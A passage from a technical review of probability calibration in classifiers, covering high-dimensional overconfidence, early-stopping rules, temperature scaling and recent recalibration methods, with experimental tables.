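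The direction of the error depends on how the number of features, d, compares with the number of cases, n. In the classical analysis, d stays fixed while n grows. The error at a given prediction is then mostly random, shrinks like 1/√n, and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues let d grow in proportion to n, which makes the random part negligible and leaves a consistent bias toward overconfidence. With few features and many cases, this bias is probably too small to notice.

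To test a correct model on real images, they drew new labels from the predicted probabilities of their CIFAR-10 model and fitted a second model to those labels. This guaranteed that the second model belonged to the right family, yet it was even more overconfident than the first. A correct model can therefore be overconfident on images too.

A correct model can also be underconfident. The proof of overconfidence extends to other symmetric curves in place of the sigmoid, provided that they flatten steadily above zero. Bai and colleagues also constructed a curve that steepens at first, and used it both to generate the labels and to fit the model. The resulting model was underconfident, but in the simulation only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

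### Penalties and corrections for logistic regression

*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, in a similar setting with normally distributed features. As the penalty grows, the model moves from overconfidence to underconfidence, so an intermediate strength balances the two. The paper compares this model with the ideal Bayesian classifier, which averages its predictions over all plausible weights and is calibrated. Computing the ideal classifier requires knowing how the data were generated, including the amount of noise in the labels.

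The penalty that gives the best calibration may not give the best predictions overall. In a related model, Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different penalties. Total loss was lowest at a penalty between the two.

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, correct the predictions after training instead. Their method, angular calibration, estimates the angle between the fitted and true weights from the data, then replaces each prediction with the frequency given by Bai and colleagues' formula for that angle. The worse the two sets of weights align, the closer the corrected predictions are to the base rate. Li and Sur prove that these predictions are calibrated when the numbers of features and cases grow in proportion, and that no other way of mapping the fitted logits to probabilities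 comes closer to the true probabilities, by either squared distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Angular calibration requires knowing the curve that relates the true logit to the probability, including its scale. Platt scaling can learn the scale from held-out cases. Li and Sur prove that if the curve is a cumulative normal distribution, which closely resembles a sigmoid, Platt scaling approaches the same optimal correction as angular calibration when the held-out set grows. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 2,000 features, the predictions of Platt scaling also approached those of angular calibration as the held-out set grew.

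## Early stopping

The same training run can produce a well-calibrated classifier or an overconfident one, depending on when it is stopped. In the car and truck experiment by Carrell and colleagues, the network that trained repeatedly on the same images was fairly well calibrated early in training and badly overconfident at the end.

### Three stopping rules

Developers usually save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They then keep one of these:

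- the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data;
- the checkpoint with the lowest classification error on held-out data;
- the last checkpoint.

Early stopping can end training when held-out cross-entropy stops falling or when the error rate does. These two criteria often give different stopping points, as in the 2017 training curve, where held-out cross-entropy rose while the error rate was still falling.

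The studies may therefore conflict partly because they used different rules for when to stop training. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana chose their networks using held-out data, whereas developers of image classifiers often keep training past the point where held-out loss is lowest.

A held-out score can also be used to decide when to end training. Under the common "patience" rule, training stops once the score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with choosing among all the checkpoints of a full run, using 26 tabular and two image data sets. With a full run, selecting by accuracy often lost no more accuracy than selecting by a loss, but with a patience of 20 epochs it could lose more. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps, so it can stay the same for 20 epochs while the network is still learning.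 No criterion was best in every case, and the study did not measure calibration.

### An example with three checkpoints

Suppose half of the held-out cases are easy and half are hard, and a binary classifier does equally well on positive and negative cases. The table gives its confidence and accuracy at three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Confidence (easy, hard) | Accuracy (easy, hard) | Error rate | Cross-entropy | Best temperature | Cross-entropy after temperature scaling |
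|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.950, 0.750 | 0.95, 0.75 | 15% | 0.380 | 1 | 0.380 |
| Middle | 0.998, 0.941 | 0.96, 0.80 | 12% | 0.436 | 2 | 0.334 |
| Last | 0.999999, 0.964 | 0.99, 0.75 | 13% | 0.499 | 3 | 0.309 |

Cross-entropy is lowest at the early checkpoint and the error rate is lowest at the middle one, so the three rules lead to three different models. The models have ECEs of 0, 9.0 and 11.2 percentage points.

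In this example, temperature scaling makes each confidence level equal to the accuracy of the predictions at that level, so the final column is the refinement error. The last checkpoint has the highest loss and ECE before scaling, but the lowest loss afterwards. It makes slightly more mistakes than the middle checkpoint but separates easy cases from hard ones much better.

The choice of loss also affects which checkpoint early stopping selects. Squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes less, is lowest at the middle checkpoint (0.110, compared with 0.118 and 0.122).

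### Why the lowest loss is a compromise

The held-out loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and Berta and colleagues found that the two usually reach their minima at different times. If calibration error reaches its minimum first, refinement error is still falling at that point, and so is the total. By the time refinement error reaches its minimum, calibration error is rising, and so is the total. The total is therefore lowest at a checkpoint between the two minima, where neither error is at its lowest.

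They showed this with an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Refinement error was lowest at a later epoch than the total loss. Compared with the epoch where total loss was lowest, this later epoch had a higher loss before temperature scaling but a lower loss after it. They had turned off weight decay to exaggerate the rise in calibration error, so an ordinary run would show a weaker effect.

To draw such a curve, they needed to estimate refinement error and calibration error after every epoch. Searching for the best possible relabelling would overfit a finite held-out set, so they used temperature scaling instead, fitting a single temperature on the held-out data each time. The loss after scaling is their estimate of refinement error, and the amount by which scaling reduces the loss is their estimate of calibration error. This method counts any calibration error that a single temperature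 can't correct as refinement error.

The extra computation is small. Cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T, so its slope changes sign only once, and repeatedly halving the search interval finds the best value in about 30 steps.

The resulting rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss after temperature scaling, then apply its fitted temperature. Temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged, so the correction can wait until training ends.

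### Gains on images and tables

Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of ResNet on three image data sets, ten times each, with ordinary weight decay and 10% of the training images held out. The table gives the average test cross-entropy after temperature scaling for three ways of choosing the checkpoint.

| Data set | Network | Lowest cross-entropy | Lowest error | Lowest cross-entropy after scaling |
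|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Compared with the usual rule in the third column, the new rule lowered the loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, where the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. It lowered the loss by 4% and 2% on CIFAR-10, but those intervals do overlap. It made almost no difference on SVHN. Choosing by error rate worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10 but less well on the other two data sets.

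After temperature scaling, ECE was between 0.6% and 2.1% under every rule. After recalibration, the choice of checkpoint therefore mainly affects how well the model separates the classes.

The tabular experiments covered 196 data sets, both binary and multiclass, with boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. On most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, choosing by the loss after scaling lowered test cross-entropy. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor cross-entropy even after scaling. Results on the smaller data sets were noisy, and no criterion was clearly best. On average, cross-entropy reached its minimum first, cross-entropy after scaling reached its minimum later, and accuracy peaked late.

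Berta and colleagues turned off label smoothing in the default settings of one of these networks because smoothing makes the loss improper. With a smoothed loss, the network could be underconfident at every late checkpoint, and stopping earlier might not correct this.

### A model in which both errors can be calculated

The effect can occur even in logistic regression, which Berta and colleagues analyzed on two equally common classes. The classes' features follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The true log-odds are then linear in the features, with weights w* = 2Σ⁻¹μ, so logistic regression can represent the true probabilities exactly.

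Two numbers describe a model with fitted weights w:

- confidence level: ‖w‖ = √(wᵀΣw)
- expertise level: a = wᵀΣw* / ‖w‖

The confidence level, ‖w‖, is the spread of the logits within a class. The expertise level, a, measures how well the fitted weights line up with the true ones. It does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Refinement error also depends only on a and falls as a rises. Calibration error is zero when the two levels are equal, so the best temperature is ‖w‖ / a.

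For example, a model with an expertise level of 2.56 misclassifies 10% of cases. If its confidence level is 3.84, its best temperature is 1.5, and only 81% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are positive.

Berta and colleagues then fitted the weights with a penalty of λ/2 times their squared length. They assumed that the features are uncorrelated within each class and that the numbers of features and cases grow in a fixed ratio. Under these assumptions, earlier results by Mai and colleagues give both levels for any λ.

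A very strong penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the model underconfident. As the penalty weakens, the weights grow, and calibration error is lowest where the confidence level is closest to the expertise level. The penalty also affects the direction of the weights. A stronger penalty reduces noise in the direction but tilts it away from the true one if some features vary more than others. Refinement error is lowest where these two effects balance best, which need not be at the λ that minimizes calibration error.

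The theory predicts that choosing λ by refinement error lowers cross-entropy by 2% in one example with half as many features as cases and a best possible error rate of 10%. Simulations with 2,000 cases closely matched the predicted curves. In other settings, the predicted reduction reached 25%.

Weakening the penalty resembles training for longer, so the model also suggests which minimum comes first:

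- If most features are about equally informative, calibration error nearly always reaches its minimum first, as it did in the image experiments.
- If a few informative features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first. Berta and colleagues suggest that this may happen in genomics.
- If the features range evenly from good to bad, either can come first, depending on the difficulty of the task and the number of features per case.

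In the second situation, the best model to recalibrate would probably still be underconfident and so need a temperature below 1. But the link to training time is only an analogy, because the theorem varies a penalty, not the number of training steps.

### Choosing models after correction

Recalibration can reverse the ranking of two models, as Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-Hoc Reversal*. They studied temperature scaling together with averaging the weights of all the checkpoints so far in a run and averaging the outputs of separately trained networks.

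They compared choosing the final epoch before applying these corrections with choosing it afterwards. The table shows test results for weight averaging followed by temperature scaling. The CIFAR-10 networks learned from different sets of human labels. The last two rows give results for binary tasks from US census data.

| Task | Wrong labels | Cross-entropy: chosen before → after correction | Error rate: chosen before → after correction |
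|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | about 0% | 0.269 → 0.270 | 9.09% → 9.10% |
| CIFAR-10, one person's label | 17% | 0.968 → 0.907 | 27.13% → 24.84% |
| CIFAR-10, worst available label | 40% | 1.483 → 1.443 | 46.12% → 44.14% |
| Income | – | 0.390 → 0.387 | 17.69% → 17.54% |
| Travel time | – | 0.597 → 0.593 | 35.46% → 35.35% |

Choosing the stopping point after correction made no difference with clean labels but helped with noisy ones. It lowered cross-entropy by less than 1% on all five binary census tasks.

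Ranjan and colleagues attribute the effect to the network memorizing wrong labels late in training while it still learns useful patterns from correctly labelled cases. As it grows more confident in the wrong labels, its loss on similar new cases rises. Consistent with this, the best temperature rose during training on the noisiest labels, and temperature scaling made the loss curve follow the error curve again.

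Temperature scaling cannot change the predicted class of a single network, so the lower error rates in the table must come from choosing a different epoch and averaging weights. The table therefore doesn't show how much recalibration contributed. Berta and colleagues isolate that contribution better because they used temperature scaling alone.

### Two proposals from October 2026

Both methods are meant to prevent the overconfidence that develops late in training without giving up the accuracy gained in later epochs.

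In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) train the corrector and the network together. Both parts minimize cross-entropy on the same training cases, but the corrector learns more slowly. In the simplest version, the corrector is the network's own last layer, so the only change to ordinary training is a lower learning rate for that layer. This fits the 2017 explanation of overconfidence, which involves growth in that layer's weights.

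| Task | Cross-entropy, ordinary training | Ordinary training with temperature scaling | Slower last layer | Accuracy: ordinary → slower last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 95.8% → 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 90.5% → 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.98 | 1.78 | 1.08 | 65.0% → 70.5% |
| 40 binary face attributes | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 89.9% → 90.8% |

The first three rows are for a 101-layer ResNet. The large gain on CIFAR-100 comes partly from higher accuracy, and the ordinary network there was weak. Berta and colleagues trained a much smaller ResNet-18 with a different recipe, and it reached 73% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.983. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling fitted on held-out data reached a cross-entropy of 0.28, which was better than the slower last layer.

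The results were mixed under distribution shift. The slower last layer had a higher cross-entropy than temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (1.57 versus 1.19), but it did better on corrupted CIFAR-100 and rotated SVHN images. Kalampalikis and colleagues leave the loss function unchanged, so a network that can fit all its training labels can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. The method probably delays overconfidence more than it removes the cause.

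Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, use an early checkpoint as a reference. In a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest around epoch 60 of 200, but accuracy kept rising slightly after that. They save the network at that point and train with two added penalties. The first penalizes predictions that move away from those of the early network. The second penalizes predictions that move away from probabilities based on how close each case is to each class's average in the early network's internal features.

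With two classes, let p₀ and q₀ be these two reference probabilities for the positive class, and let α and β be the weights of the penalties. For a case with label y, the combined loss is lowest at

p = (y + αp₀ + βq₀) / (1 + α + β)

With α = β = 0.2, a positive case has a target of 0.89 if both references are 0.6, and 0.99 if both are 0.98. Label smoothing would give both cases the same target. If the references equal the true probability, the expected loss is still lowest at that probability, so the method avoids the bias of label smoothing to the extent that the early network's probabilities are correct.

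The table gives ECEs for the ResNet on images and for Llama 3 8B, a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. It also includes the results of using a later, more accurate checkpoint as the reference.

| Task | Ordinary training | Late reference | Early reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.36% | 2.14% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.19% | 6.24% | 1.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.54% | 3.63% | 1.38% |
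| ARC-Challenge | 17.24% | 9.71% | 3.60% |
| ARC-Easy | 6.54% | 6.64% | 1.67% |
| SciQ | 6.42% | 5.11% | 2.19% |

With the early reference, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training on every task. The comparison of early and late references is good evidence that the benefit comes from the early network's uncertainty and not just from having a penalty. But Xie and colleagues did not include temperature scaling among the competing methods, which matters because the confidence-restraining methods that Wang and colleagues tested rarely kept their advantage after recalibration.

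### The cost in held-out data

Early stopping and recalibration both need labelled cases that the network has not trained on. The slower-last-layer method needs none for recalibration, but the early-reference method uses validation data to choose its reference epoch.

When a public data set has only a training set and a test set, the cases for temperature scaling have to come from one of the two. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) notes that holding out training cases makes the network no longer comparable with others trained on the full set. Using test cases avoids this problem but makes the results noisier. To reduce the noise, the paper splits the test set in half, fits a temperature on each half and tests it on the other, and averages the results over five random splits.

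Berta and colleagues used the same held-out cases to choose the checkpoint and to fit its temperature. They found that this worked as well as a five-fold cross-validated version despite the risk of overfitting, perhaps because temperature scaling fits only one number. A standard approximation supports this explanation, since it implies that fitting one parameter on N cases makes the loss on those cases about 1/N lower than the loss on new ones. With the 5,000 held-out images in the CIFAR experiments, that is 0.0002, far less than the gains of 0.003 to 0.032 in the table.

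Choosing among hundreds of checkpoints makes the held-out estimate somewhat more optimistic, and the choice itself is unreliable when the held-out set is small. In the tabular experiments, the advantage of choosing the checkpoint after scaling became clear only at around 10,000 cases, 1,600 of them held out.

Fitting the temperature on the training set would save data, but if the network classifies every training case correctly, the best temperature on that set is close to zero, which would make the network even more confident. Futami and Fujisawa prove a bound for recalibration by binning. Reusing the training data adds an overfitting term to this bound, so in their analysis reuse is harmless only when that term is small compared with the other errors.

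Ensembles make it harder to choose held-out data. If each network holds out different cases, the ensemble can learn from all the data, but no shared held-out set is left for testing the averaged predictions. Calibrating each network separately does not solve this, because averaging calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, propose a compromise in which the held-out sets partly overlap. In their experiments on image, graph, tabular and text data, choosing the stopping point and temperature for the whole ensemble generally matched or beat choosing them for each network separately, though the benefit varied a lot between tasks.
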